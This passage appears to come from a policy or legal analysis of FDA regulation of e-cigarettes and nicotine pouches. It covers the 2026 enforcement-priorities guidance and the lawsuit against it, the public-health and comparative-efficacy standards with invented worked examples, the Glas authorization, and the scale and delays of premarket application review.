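The first category was easy to enforce because an inspector could identify a mango pod by sight, while the other two required judging a company's conduct. The FDA had singled out cartridges because the 2019 government survey showed that young people overwhelmingly preferred them. Teenagers who wanted sweet flavors then moved to disposables, which the first category did not cover. A priority list tied to one design can go out of date within a year, and this one formally remained in force until May 2026.

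### Tolerance without a written policy

The court's one-year period ended in September 2021 at the latest, with many applications undecided. The FDA could then act against any unauthorized e-cigarette, but it mostly left those with pending applications alone. In 2021 it published a list of products with timely applications, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA establishes enforcement priorities policy for unauthorized ENDS and nicotine pouch products*. A 2022 warning letter to the company SV3 covered some of its unauthorized products but not those still under review. None of the FDA's complaints seeking fines appears to have involved a product with a pending application, according to the law-firm blog Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026).

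The FDA also appeared to take no action against synthetic nicotine companies that had applied on time, although the 2022 law allowed no such leniency after 13 July 2022.

In June 2022 a trade association, the American Vapor Manufacturers, petitioned the FDA to put this practice in writing, with a policy that would let refillable synthetic liquids stay on sale once their applications had passed the first checks. The FDA rejected the petition in February 2023, citing Grimm's ruling and saying that permitting the sale of products that cannot lawfully be sold was “outside of its statutory authority”.

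By 2025 the FDA was becoming stricter. R.J. Reynolds announced that it would sell an e-cigarette called Vuse One while its application was pending, and the FDA wrote to remind the company that this was illegal. A seizure of more than 2.1 million e-cigarettes that September reportedly included products whose makers had met the 2020 application deadline. That autumn the FDA took down its web page listing applications filed on time. In March 2026 Bret Koplow, the acting director of the tobacco center, told a conference that a new list could help sell products that no scientist had reviewed. As late as 6 May 2026, the FDA stated on its website that a pending application gave no “legal safe harbor”.

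### The guidance of 8 May 2026

Two days later the FDA issued the policy it had said it had no power to adopt. The FDA's six-page *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026) repeats that every new product without authorization is illegal, then sets out which ones the agency generally will not pursue. The policy covers e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, which users place between the gum and the lip.

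To qualify, a product must have a pending application that the FDA has accepted and filed. Acceptance means that the required parts are there, and filing means that they contain enough information for scientists to begin a review. A modified version of an authorized product qualifies if the FDA has accepted its supplemental application and has had it for more than 180 days. For e-cigarettes in flavors other than tobacco, the FDA must also have determined that the application contains the data needed to judge the product against the public-health standard. The agency did not explain how it would record that decision. Regulatory Oversight suggests that the agency may look for evidence that the flavored product helps smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one does.

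The FDA will prioritize enforcement against products that show cartoon-like characters, hide the fact that they are vapes, or look like toys, phones or gaming devices, even if they qualify. It will also consider unusual dangers, such as high nicotine content, a risk of fire, packaging that a child can open, or more reports of unexpected side effects than authorized products have. Flavor alone does not disqualify a product, which is a large change from 2020.

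Only applications submitted on or after 4 November 2021 count, because that is when the FDA's rule on the contents of applications took effect. If a company met the court's deadline in September 2020 and is still waiting for an answer, that application does not qualify it for protection. The FDA describes everything outside the protected categories as subject to prioritized enforcement. The National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) warns makers that having met an earlier deadline gives them no protection. The agency had a technical reason for the cutoff, since the older applications did not go through the same checks, but the cutoff perversely leaves the companies that obeyed first worse off than those that came later.

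Unlike its predecessors, the 2026 guidance also covers new products. The 2016 and 2017 policies applied only to products that were on sale on 8 August 2016, and were meant to ease an established market into a new law. The 2026 guidance has no such cutoff date, so a company can launch a new e-cigarette as soon as its application reaches scientific review and sell it until the FDA decides.

The FDA promised a web page naming the protected products and their makers. Companies have to ask to be on it, and the agency will add and remove names as applications progress. The FDA cautioned that a listing does not rule out enforcement or affect whether the product will be authorized. Dickos noted on 17 August 2026 that the agency had not said when it would publish the page.

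### Release without comment, and Makary's resignation

Federal law and the FDA's own procedures normally require the agency to take public comments before issuing guidance that makes a major change. It can skip this step if prior comment is "not feasible or appropriate". In the official notice, published on 12 May, the FDA said it met this test because the guidance was needed to promote transparency and use enforcement resources efficiently. It is hard to see how a wish for transparency could justify skipping public comment, and the FDA cited no emergency in the notice. The agency does accept comments now that the guidance is in force.

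Three offices in the Center for Tobacco Products prepared the policy document, according to its first footnote. Perrone (2026) gave a different account for the Associated Press in *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials*. Two anonymous staff members told him that some officials responsible for enforcing vaping rules had not been consulted and had learned of the policy the night before it came out. Staff then spent hours in meetings working out how to apply it. Both accounts could be true if a few people in each office did the drafting. Mitch Zeller, the center's former director, wondered whether its experts had opposed the policy and been ordered to go ahead. The health department did not answer questions about where the policy came from.

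The timing added to the suspicion, because the FDA posted the guidance hours after news reports that President Trump had approved a plan to fire its commissioner, Marty Makary, who resigned the following week. Trump had promised to "save" vaping during his campaign, and tobacco companies had given millions of dollars to political committees that supported him. Makary had been skeptical of the industry, and in February one of his deputies blocked the first authorization of fruit-flavored e-cigarettes, which the FDA granted only in Makary's last full week. These events are consistent with pressure from the White House, but no document or named official has confirmed who ordered the guidance.

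Three days after the release, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 21 states urged the FDA to reconsider. They can still pursue sellers themselves, and some have pressed payment companies to stop serving shops that sell unauthorized vapes.

### The lawsuit of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, six other organizations, a pediatrician and a mother sued in the same Maryland court. Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026) reported that the mother's children had become addicted to nicotine through flavored e-cigarettes. The plaintiffs want the court to strike down the guidance and forbid the list. In six claims that resemble those of 2018, they argue that the FDA has replaced premarket review with a system of its own, failed to explain why it had changed its position on flavors, and needed to consult the public first.

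The plaintiffs can now cite the FDA's own earlier statements. In its 2023 reply to the American Vapor Manufacturers, the agency treated Grimm's ruling as a reason it could not spare a whole category of pending products. In draft guidance of March 2026, it wrote that it had never seen enough evidence that the benefits of a flavor with strong appeal to young people outweigh the risk to them. The FDA mentioned neither statement in its May document. An agency may change its position, but courts expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons, so the plaintiffs have a strong case on this point.

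Lawyers who follow the FDA expect it to stress how much narrower the new policy is than the 2017 one Grimm struck down, which let makers go five years without applying. In Regulatory Oversight's *Advocacy Groups Sue FDA Over May 2026 Enforcement Guidance* (2026), the firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the new policy covers only applications that have passed two checks and excludes products with youth-appealing designs. The FDA may also challenge the plaintiffs' right to sue, because in 2024 the Supreme Court made it harder for organizations to show that a government policy has harmed them. That is probably why a doctor and a parent joined the case.

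The list may be the weakest part of the FDA's position. Dickos compares it with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a program that shielded some immigrants from deportation for two years at a time. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that judges could review that program because the government had gone beyond passive non-enforcement and created a process for requesting and granting relief. Under the 2026 guidance, companies ask for a place on the list, and the FDA examines their data and publishes the result. The government can answer that the immigration program also made people eligible for benefits such as Social Security, while a listed company gets only a sign that the FDA will probably not take action against it, though that sign matters a great deal to a company that wants its products in shops.

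The maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavored e-liquid, has since asked to join the case to defend the guidance. It told the court that striking the guidance down could force its products off the shelves, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*. Two societies of lung physicians have filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, according to the American Thoracic Society's *ATS & CHEST File Joint Amicus Brief*. As of August 2026, the court had not ruled and the guidance was still in effect. If the FDA lost, it would no longer have the published policy or the list, but it would not have to remove any products, since it could still decide case by case whom to pursue.

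### Does tolerance empty the approval requirement?

The best argument for tolerance is that the delay is the government's fault. The FDA routinely misses its 180-day deadline for deciding on applications. If it strictly enforces the ban in the meantime, it penalizes makers for its own backlog and denies smokers some products that it will eventually approve. Altria and Reynolds subsidiaries complain that late reviews hold up their products for years while illegal Chinese ones sell widely, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. In a separate suit over the application rules, Altria (2026) describes the May guidance as an attempt to soften the effects of slow reviews.

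The FDA also admits that it cannot pursue every unauthorized product, so it has to choose which to pursue first. It makes sense to leave until last an e-cigarette whose maker has submitted emissions tests and a full list of ingredients. Robyn Gougelet, a vice president at Juul, told the Associated Press that flavored vapes were already on sale and that the only choice was whether they would be regulated or smuggled. She has a commercial interest, but she is right that shops were already selling them.

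Scarce resources explain why the FDA sets priorities, but not why it should publish the names of the products it will spare. A list would help shopkeepers, who often cannot tell a pending product from one whose maker never applied. But they and their customers may mistake it for a list of approved products, as Koplow's remarks in March implied. *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass* (Richardson, 2026) makes the wider objection that Congress required a full scientific review before sale, and that filing an application is no substitute for one.

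Letting a product stay on sale during review also changes the applicant's incentives. A company that cannot sell until it has an answer will press for a quick one and send whatever data the reviewers request. Once its product is on sale, delay does it little harm, and a company that expects a refusal gains from every extra month. The FDA also hears fewer complaints about slow reviews. If it eventually refuses the product, it must take it away from people who have come to depend on it and face a company with revenue to spend on lawyers.

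These problems are tolerable in a transition that covers only existing products and has an end. The 2016 timetable and Grimm's order met both conditions, and were defensible compromises between taking all unreviewed products off the market and giving up on review. The 2026 guidance meets neither, and would be easier to defend if each product's protection expired after a set period, giving both the maker and the FDA a reason to finish. But an expiry date works only if the agency enforces it. Grimm's one-year limit passed in 2021 and Congress's limit for synthetic nicotine passed in 2022, and both times the FDA largely let companies with pending applications keep selling.

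## Setting the standard and proving that a product meets it

Once an application reaches scientific review, the FDA has to weigh the product's benefits against its harms across the whole population. Congress left the agency to decide how many smokers have to switch to the product to make up for each teenager who starts using it.

### The statutory test

Under Section 910, the FDA must refuse an application if the factory breaks manufacturing rules, the label is false or misleading, the product departs from a product standard without good reason, or the applicant has not met the public-health standard. The last of these grounds matters most for e-cigarettes.

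The Act requires the FDA to consider risks and benefits to “the population as a whole”, including people who do not use the product. The agency must take two likelihoods into account:

- that existing users of tobacco products will stop using them
- that people who do not use tobacco products will start

Under a literal reading of the law, a smoker who switches to vaping has not stopped using tobacco products, because the law classes e-cigarettes as tobacco products. The FDA nevertheless counts switching as a benefit, along with smoking far fewer cigarettes. That reading is sensible, because the two likelihoods are only part of a wider balance of risks and benefits, and ignoring these changes would leave out most of the benefit of an e-cigarette.

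Under the Act, the FDA should rely on “well-controlled investigations” where appropriate, which may include clinical studies. It may also accept other valid scientific evidence if that is enough to evaluate the product. The applicant bears the burden of proof.

The FDA can also use information from outside the application. National surveys can establish that flavored e-cigarettes in general attract young people, and the agency can count that evidence against every flavored product. But the maker usually has to prove the benefit to smokers with data on its own product.

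When the FDA refuses an application, it must tell the applicant, as far as practicable, what would make the application approvable. When it grants one, it can restrict how the product is sold. It can later withdraw the authorization if selling the product is no longer appropriate for public health, but it must first give the maker notice and a chance for an informal hearing.

### What an application must contain

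The 2021 rule turned the Act's short list of contents into a long one. According to eCFR's *Premarket Tobacco Product Applications*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, an application must have eleven parts:

- general information that identifies the product, such as its flavor, nicotine strength and volume of liquid
- a description of the product, including problems with prototypes or earlier versions
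- product samples, which the FDA may request after accepting the application
- labels and marketing plans
- a statement of compliance with environmental-review rules
- a summary
- the product's formulation, including design measurements and shelf life
- manufacturing methods and quality controls
- research on health risks
- the expected effect on the population as a whole
- a certification statement

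In the engineering section alone, the maker of an e-cigarette device must give target values for more than 20 features, including the resistance of the heating coil, the battery's voltage range and the temperature of the aerosol. It must also supply test data for most of these features. An accredited laboratory must test the liquid for microbes and certain cancer-causing chemicals at the beginning, middle and end of its shelf life.

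The health section must include all the research that the applicant knows of or should know of, whether favorable or not. It covers the chemicals that reach users and bystanders, the product's toxicity and how addictive it is likely to be. It also covers whether smokers will switch to e-cigarettes, use both e-cigarettes and cigarettes, or go back to cigarettes, and whether people who would have quit nicotine altogether will keep using it. An applicant can rely on published studies, or on research into a similar product if it can justify the comparison. If no substantial information exists on a required topic, the applicant may have to run its own study.

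Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), which NJOY and a sister company filed in a Texas federal court that September, calls the rule's new demands “onerous”. The companies also object to how many products need an application. The FDA considers a product new even if the change is too small to measure in the finished item. The companies give the example of a cigarette maker that replaces the antimicrobial agent in the paper around a filter.

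Some of the detail is clearly necessary, because reviewers cannot judge what a device emits without knowing how hot it gets. But the rule is far more specific about batteries than about the evidence on which most applications for flavored products have failed. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that the rule never mentions a comparison between flavored and tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes.

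On 28 September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider replacing the rule, citing the illegal market and the pace of new products. A new rule could shorten the application, but it could not change the public-health standard, which is in the statute.

### A worked balance

The core of the test can be written as a subtraction:

net benefit = (extra adults who switch × gain per switcher) − (extra young users × harm per young user)

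"Extra" means people who switch or start only because this product is on sale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 adult smokers try a new e-cigarette and 10 percent of them switch because of it, each gaining two years of healthy life. The product also draws in 15,000 extra young users, who lose one year each on average.

| Invented case | Gain to adults (years) | Harm to young users (years) | Net (years) |
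|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 20,000 | 15,000 | +5,000 |
| Harm per young user counts double | 20,000 | 30,000 | −10,000 |
| Only 7 percent of smokers switch | 14,000 | 15,000 | −1,000 |
| Half as many young people start | 20,000 | 7,500 | +12,500 |

Under the starting assumptions, the product passes if more than 7.5 percent of smokers switch. A study that estimated the rate at between 6 and 12 percent would not settle whether it passes. Doubling the weight given to young people also changes approval to refusal, even though the facts about the product are the same. Someone might double the weight because teenagers are less able to consent to the risk, or because addiction is bad for them even if they never fall ill.

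The statute does not specify how to weigh a product's benefits against its harms, including what a year of healthy life is worth or whether harm to a 16-year-old counts for more than the same harm to a 50-year-old smoker. Two careful reviewers could therefore accept the same studies and reach opposite conclusions. The FDA does not publish a formula with its own weights either, so an applicant cannot work out in advance how many smokers would have to switch to its product for it to be approved.

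### The comparative-efficacy standard

For flavored products, the FDA has filled part of this gap with the comparative-efficacy standard. An e-cigarette in any flavor other than tobacco must do more than a tobacco-flavored one to help adult smokers switch completely or cut down substantially. According to Wilson's opinion in *VDX Distro* (2026), the agency requires this additional benefit to justify an additional risk. Flavored e-cigarettes carry a known and substantial risk that young people will take them up, and tobacco-flavored ones have not been shown to carry the same risk.

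In the invented example, the choice of comparison reverses the result. Suppose a tobacco-flavored e-cigarette is already on sale, and that 8,000 of the 10,000 switchers and 2,000 of the 15,000 young users would have used it anyway. Adding the flavored product then brings only 2,000 more switchers, who gain 4,000 years, and 13,000 more young users, who lose 13,000. That is a net loss of 9,000 years, whereas the product showed a net gain when compared with a market that had only cigarettes. To break even, it would need to bring 6,500 additional switchers instead of 2,000.

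The FDA at first hoped that menthol would be a partial exception. Young people used it less than fruit or mint, and it seemed a natural substitute for menthol cigarettes. According to Wilson, the agency had concluded by October 2022 that national data did not show that menthol smokers who wanted to quit or switch preferred menthol e-cigarettes to tobacco-flavored ones. It decided to require the same kind of evidence for menthol as for other flavors.

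The FDA has indicated that two kinds of study are most likely to satisfy it, according to *FDA Formalizes a Flavor-Specific PMTA Framework as Youth Vaping Continues to Decline* (2026), a National Law Review article by the law firm Keller and Heckman. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign smokers to a flavored or a tobacco-flavored e-cigarette and later count how many in each group have switched from cigarettes. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the flavor. In a longitudinal cohort study, researchers follow smokers over time as they use products they chose themselves. This is closer to real life, but smokers who choose mango may differ from those who choose tobacco. They may, for example, be more eager to give up cigarettes. The FDA will also consider other evidence if it is equally robust.

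Either kind of study has to be large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 percent of smokers switch with a tobacco-flavored device and 26 percent with a flavored one. With 200 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +14 percentage points, so the maker cannot rule out that the flavor made no difference. With 1,000 in each group, the interval runs from about +2 to +10 points, which is enough to show that the flavor helped. A small company with a better product might not be able to afford a study large enough to show it.

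In draft guidance from March 2026, the FDA proposed that the added benefit a flavored e-cigarette must show should depend on how much the flavor appeals to young people. A fruit or candy flavor would need a large benefit, while a coffee, tea or spice flavor might need only a small one if young people found it less appealing, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Flavored ENDS PMTAs* (2026). To measure appeal, the agency suggested blinded panels in which people compare a new flavor with familiar ones without vaping. Adults aged 18 to 21 could stand in for teenagers, since testing on minors raises ethical problems.

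The FDA cited data on young users to support its harsher treatment of fruit flavors. Those who preferred fruit were about twice as likely as others to have used an e-cigarette as their first tobacco product. Young people who used flavors such as fruit and candy had nearly four times the odds of still vaping six months later than those who used only tobacco, menthol, mint or unflavored products. These are associations, and teenagers already inclined to keep vaping may have preferred fruit. The data still fit the agency's view that flavors affect both whether young people start vaping and whether they continue.

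The sliding scale is more reasonable than a single standard for every flavor, but the FDA did not quantify it. UCSF (2026), a medical university in San Francisco, complained in a comment on the draft that the agency gave no guidance on how to show that the benefits to adults outweigh the risks to young people, and warned that companies could manipulate the estimates. The draft is non-binding, so a company that followed it might still be denied authorization.

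### Vuse Solo, NJOY menthol and Glas

The FDA has authorized e-cigarettes on three kinds of evidence. In October 2021 it authorized its first e-cigarette products, the Vuse Solo device and two tobacco-flavored cartridges from R.J. Reynolds Vapor Company. The main evidence was toxicological. The aerosol was significantly less toxic than cigarette smoke, and people who used only the authorized products had less exposure to harmful chemicals than smokers did. The FDA concluded that the benefit to smokers who switched or cut down substantially would outweigh the risk to young people. It knew that some high school students named Vuse as their usual brand, but it judged that tobacco flavor appealed less to people that age. Because the cartridges were tobacco-flavored, Reynolds did not have to show that they worked better than another e-cigarette. The FDA refused ten flavored Vuse Solo products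 at the same time.

In June 2024, NJOY met the comparative-efficacy standard for its four menthol products. ABC News reported that the evidence showed adults who used menthol were significantly more likely to quit or cut down on cigarettes than those who used tobacco flavors. Juul later met the same standard for menthol. Flavored products can therefore meet it, although Wilson described such authorizations as “vanishingly rare”.

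In its review of NJOY's menthol products, the FDA also wrote that a lock on the device itself might reduce the amount of adult benefit that a flavored product had to show, though limits on advertising and sales could not. A shop's identity check does not stop most young people who vape, because they get their e-cigarettes from friends or family, or steal them.

Glas, a small company in Los Angeles, took that route. Its pods fit a rechargeable device that works only after the user proves their age and identity with a government-issued ID and pairs the device with a smartphone by Bluetooth. The device stops working when separated from the phone, and the app runs random biometric checks to confirm that the registered user is the one vaping. The FDA (2026) reports that in Glas's tests, most adults aged 21 and over completed the age check, while younger people could not.

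Glas applied in 2021, and the FDA initially rejected the application. In February 2026 agency scientists reversed course and signed off on several flavors because they had concluded that children were unlikely to use the locked products. One of Commissioner Makary's deputies blocked the decision, and the FDA did not authorize any Glas pods until May, when it authorized four. The National Law Review noted that these were two menthols, a mango flavor called Gold and a blueberry flavor called Sapphire. The authorization requires Glas to aim its advertising at adults 21 and over and to report on how well its measures keep young people away.

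The FDA did not publish its reasons until June, when it released a six-page memo. Smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely over a three-month study. But adults who used the mango and blueberry pods showed no statistically significant difference from those who used a tobacco-flavored e-cigarette, so the fruit pods had not met the standard that NJOY met. ABC News reported that the FDA excused the pods from that standard because it judged that they posed little risk of youth use.

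This reasoning is sound if the lock works. In the invented example, a lock that kept out all 13,000 additional young users would prevent the added harm, so even a fruit pod that helped smokers no more than a tobacco pod would be acceptable. If the lock kept out only half, 6,500 additional young users would remain, and even with 2,000 more smokers switching, there would be a net loss of 2,500 years. The case for Glas therefore depends on how well the lock works in ordinary use, including when an adult unlocks the device and hands it to a teenager between checks. The lock may also put off some adult smokers, particularly those without a smartphone.

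The memo omits the number of smokers Glas studied, so readers cannot tell whether the fruit flavors made no difference or the study was too small to detect one. By contrast, the FDA's 2025 memo on Juul's menthol products was more than 90 pages long and drew on research involving 50,000 people. The Glas decision is also hard to reconcile with the draft guidance issued two months earlier, in which the FDA warned that a company relying solely on a lock for a fruit or candy flavor faced an "especially high burden". The agency may have had strong evidence that Glas met that burden, but it has not published enough to show it.

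UCSF objected to locks more generally. It argued that they threaten privacy, that nobody had shown they reduce youth use, and that a two-way Bluetooth connection could let companies remotely make a device more addictive. The last danger is speculative, but the FDA could address it by banning such adjustments as a condition of authorization.

### Vagueness, discretion and the comparison with cigarettes

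VDX argued that the public-health standard was so vague that it violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires a law to give ordinary people a fair chance to know what it prohibits. Wilson answered that the standard tells the FDA how to judge applications and doesn't prohibit anything, so a company whose application fails has broken no law. The Act does prohibit selling without authorization, but that prohibition is clear.

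This is enough to reject the constitutional claim, but a company must still decide whether to pay for a trial without knowing what result would be good enough. The FDA must explain how a refused application could be fixed, which helps somewhat, but the explanation comes after the company has spent its money. The FDA could give earlier notice by publishing the minimum added benefit it requires for each group of flavors, even if it allowed exceptions.

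A broad standard also leaves room for political or personal preferences. Agency scientists and a senior official reached different conclusions about Glas in February, and the FDA authorized the pods in May with no change in the statute. The argument for discretion is that products and evidence change too quickly for a fixed formula. Courts also give agencies considerable freedom on scientific questions if they explain their decisions. A full explanation is therefore especially important when an agency departs from its usual test, as the FDA did with Glas.

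VDX also complained that the FDA had considered only adult smokers and young people, although the Act refers to the whole population. Wilson replied that the Act itself focuses on users who may stop and non-users who may start, and that the agency had reasonably chosen the groups in which those changes were most likely. Considering only these groups does leave people out. UCSF raised a related concern, that flavored e-cigarettes also harm the adults who use them.

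There is also disagreement about how much risk young people now face. The share of high school students who vape fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 7.1 percent in 2025, and National Law Review criticizes the FDA for leaving the 2025 figure out of its draft guidance. It adds that students most often try vaping because a friend does. In the VDX case, the FDA replied that its own restrictions on flavors had contributed to the decline and that youth use was still worryingly high. About 27 percent of young people who vaped in 2022 used menthol. The FDA's reply is plausible, because a policy that works will reduce the problem that justified it. But if any decline counts as a reason to keep the standard, the FDA should be able to name a level of youth use at which it would relax it.

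The deepest disagreement is over what flavored e-cigarettes should be compared with. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review argue that the FDA should compare them with cigarettes, since nothing in the Act requires them to outperform tobacco-flavored e-cigarettes. The Supreme Court, however, has described the public-health standard as "inherently comparative" and said it allows comparisons among new products as well as with those already on sale. Separately, the Fifth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that the FDA had not adopted its flavor test by a lawful procedure, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*.

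Each side is right about some smokers. Some will not use tobacco-flavored pods, so their alternative to a mango pod is a cigarette, while others would accept either flavor, so their alternative is a tobacco-flavored pod. A good comparative trial measures how many smokers are in each group, which is a strong argument for the FDA's approach. The American College of Physicians' *Comments in Docket No. FDA-2026-D-1817* (2026), a letter signed by medical and public-health organizations, supports the agency's view that flavored products pose a greater risk to young people than tobacco-flavored ones.

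A trial does not measure the illegal market, though. *FDA vape regulation "untethered from reality"* (Bates, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that the FDA's draft ignores how people and markets behave. Suppose that 12,000 of the 13,000 additional young users in the invented example would otherwise have used illegal fruit-flavored vapes. The authorized product would then add only 1,000 young users, and the net loss of 9,000 years would become a gain of 3,000. The gain would shrink if many of the adults would also have switched to illegal vapes. An agency that assumes refused products disappear will overstate the benefit of refusing them. But if it accepts illegal sales as a reason for approval, its own failure to stop those sales will strengthen the case for approving products.

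E-cigarettes also face a stricter test than cigarettes, because cigarettes sold before the 2007 cut-off date, and new ones that resemble them, don't have to benefit public health. The FDA can also withdraw an e-cigarette's authorization if the balance of risks changes, whereas old cigarettes don't need authorization. Congress can defend this as a political compromise, since it was unwilling to ban cigarettes but could still prevent a new source of addiction. That explains why e-cigarettes need review, but it doesn't justify ignoring the cigarettes that smokers will keep buying when the FDA refuses an alternative.

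## Reviewing millions of applications

The FDA received just over a thousand applications for tobacco products in 2018 and 2019, and more than 25 million in 2020 and 2021, according to *Tobacco Products*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The law gave the FDA 180 days to review each premarket tobacco product application (PMTA). By the end of September 2025, the FDA had authorized 69 products through PMTAs, including 39 e-cigarettes, and had turned away most of the rest before any scientist assessed them.

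### The three phases of review

A PMTA must first pass the acceptance and filing checks. The acceptance check is supposed to be simple. Staff confirm that the application is in English, concerns a tobacco product and uses the right forms. An application can fail the filing check over details such as incorrect design measurements.

The scientific review comes last and draws on chemistry, engineering, pharmacology, toxicology and epidemiology. According to Helix Innovations, the Altria pouch maker that is suing over the delays, FDA scientists told a roundtable in February 2026 that reviewing an e-cigarette includes checking the laboratory's test methods, which chemicals could pass from the materials into the liquid, and estimates of the added lifetime risk of cancer. If the scientists find a gap, the agency can send a deficiency letter asking the company to fill it, or refuse the product. Between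 October 2019 and September 2025, the FDA sent about 1,200 deficiency letters and issued nearly 1.5 million marketing denial orders.

The preliminary checks alone have sometimes taken as long as Congress allowed for the whole process. In June 2024 Helix applied to sell its on! PLUS nicotine pouches. After 179 days the FDA refused to accept the applications because they included an old version of one form. Helix resubmitted them three days later, and the agency authorized six of the pouches in December 2025, a year and a half after the first attempt. Applications for other Helix pouches waited 321 days for acceptance. These examples come from a plaintiff, which naturally picks its worst cases, but GAO also found that the FDA had missed its own goals for the screening phase. *FDA Can't 'Refuse To File' Tobacco Applications, Suit Says* (Curley, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the maker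 of Zone pouches, which alleges that the agency stalled and then refused to file its applications.

### When the 180 days begin

The Act requires a decision within 180 days “after the receipt of an application”. Under the 2021 rule, the FDA starts counting only when it has received the last piece of required information, usually the product samples. A company may not send these until the agency has accepted its application and asked for them. The FDA also declined to set deadlines for acceptance and filing, saying it wanted some flexibility while it gained experience. A company can therefore wait many months before the 180 days begin.

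For the 2020 applications, the FDA started the 180-day clock later than its own rule allowed. The health department's inspector general found that the agency counted only from the start of scientific review, because it believed that reviewing millions of products in 180 days was almost impossible. The FDA still missed the deadline. Scientific review alone took between 483 and 633 days for the 15 products it had authorized by the time of the audit. The FDA later began counting from acceptance review, which is much closer to what the statute says.

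A missed deadline has no automatic consequence, and the product remains illegal until the FDA issues an order.

### Counting the applications

Published application totals range from under five million to almost 27 million, mainly because they cover different periods. The FDA counts products rather than documents, and treats each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size as a separate product. A company that made 500 flavors in six strengths and five bottle sizes could therefore include 15,000 products in one submission.

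| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4.8 million | The FDA's early tally, published in February 2021, of products in PMTAs sent by the September 2020 deadline |
| Nearly 6.7 million | E-cigarette products in the inspector general's audit |
| 8.0 million | All PMTAs received from October 2019 to September 2020 |
| 25.4 million | All PMTAs received from October 2019 to September 2021 |
| 26.6 million | All PMTAs received from October 2019 to September 2025 |

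The figure of about six million applications in court cases is close to the one in *FDA's Premarket Tobacco Applications Review Process for Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* (2023), an audit by the HHS inspector general. The count of 8.0 million is higher partly because it includes more than a million applications that arrived in the three weeks from 10 September 2020, at or after the court's deadline.

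Most of the jump to 25.4 million came from one company, which the FDA does not name. According to the notes in the FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases*, a single submission covered more than 17 million products, nearly two-thirds of all the PMTAs the FDA received between 2019 and 2025. The FDA decided these applications in the year to September 2023, when it refused to accept 17.3 million in all. Another five million or so failed at the filing stage in the year to September 2021, most of them from JD Nova, a maker of e-liquids.

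The agency's figures to September 2025 show what happened to the whole 26.6 million:

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at acceptance | 19.75 million | 74% |
| Refused at filing | 5.17 million | 19% |
| Marketing denial order | 1.49 million | 6% |
| Withdrawn or closed | 83,000 | 0.3% |
| Authorized | 69 | 0.0003% |
| Undecided | about 153,000 | 0.6% |

Critics often compare the few authorizations with the total number of applications, which is misleading. NACS, the convenience-store trade association, complained in its *Final Letter to FDA on Illicit Nicotine Products* that the agency had authorized only 39 vapor products and 26 pouches out of more than 26 million applications. But that total includes a submission for 17 million liquids, which no company could have made and sold. Even without that submission, the process does not look healthy, since about four in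 five of the remaining applications failed before scientific review.

### How long companies have waited

GAO found that from 2018 to 2025, the FDA took an average of 507 days to complete its review of an application. That average is a poor guide to what a serious applicant can expect. If GAO weighted every application equally, the average mostly reflects how long the FDA took to reject a few enormous submissions. NJOY, for example, waited between 777 and 1,564 days for its authorizations.

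At the end of 2025, 131,915 applications were still undecided after an average wait of 1,266 days, according to R Street Institute's *The Public Health Cost of FDA’s Tobacco Review Delays* (2026). These include substantial equivalence reports and other types of application as well as PMTAs. The institute, a think tank that favors lower-risk alternatives to cigarettes, argues that delay leads to deaths if it keeps people smoking. It cites a review of trials which estimated that 8 to 11 of every 100 people using nicotine e-cigarettes might quit smoking, compared with 6 of every 100 using patches or gum. That is good evidence for e-cigarettes in general, but nobody has measured how many more smokers each delayed product would have helped.

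Counts of the backlog also differ by source. The inspector general reported that 53,128 e-cigarette applications from September 2020 were still undecided two years later. The FDA's figures imply that nearly 18 million PMTAs were pending at about the same time, almost all from the one company.

Koplow, the tobacco center's acting director, said that the agency had cut the backlog by about 70 percent in 2025 and had no applications waiting for acceptance review, according to Tobacco Reporter's *CTP Director Touts Progress, Future in Statement*. Published figures support the first claim, showing that pending PMTAs fell from about 483,000 to 153,000 between October 2024 and September 2025. Over the same period, the FDA issued 187,071 denials, refused to accept 169,617 applications and authorized 25 products, five of them e-cigarettes. Clearing out hopeless applications frees reviewers to work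 on the others, but it is only weak evidence of how quickly the FDA can approve a good product.

GAO could not say either. The FDA has time goals for the steps of its scientific review, but its data system was not designed to track them, so managers cannot tell whether staff are meeting the goals. GAO recommended that the agency start collecting the data. It had made a similar recommendation in 2013, and the FDA responded by setting and monitoring time frames for substantial equivalence reports, exemption requests and modified risk applications. GAO then closed the 2013 recommendation as implemented, though its account of the FDA's response did not mention PMTAs, which were rare until 2020.

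### Fees and staff

The tobacco industry pays for the FDA's tobacco center through user fees. The 2009 Act required fees on six classes of product: cigarettes, cigars, snuff, chewing tobacco, pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco. E-cigarettes were not on the list. When the FDA brought them under the Act in 2016, it concluded that it could not charge their makers unless Congress added them. Cigarette companies therefore paid most of the cost of reviewing e-cigarettes, which compete with cigarettes.

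Congress also fixed the total fees collected each year, so fee revenue did not increase when the applications arrived. Companies pay according to their share of sales, so there is no charge for filing a PMTA, only the work of preparing it. Even a small charge per product would have discouraged most of the bulk filings. At $10 each, 17 million applications would have cost $170 million.

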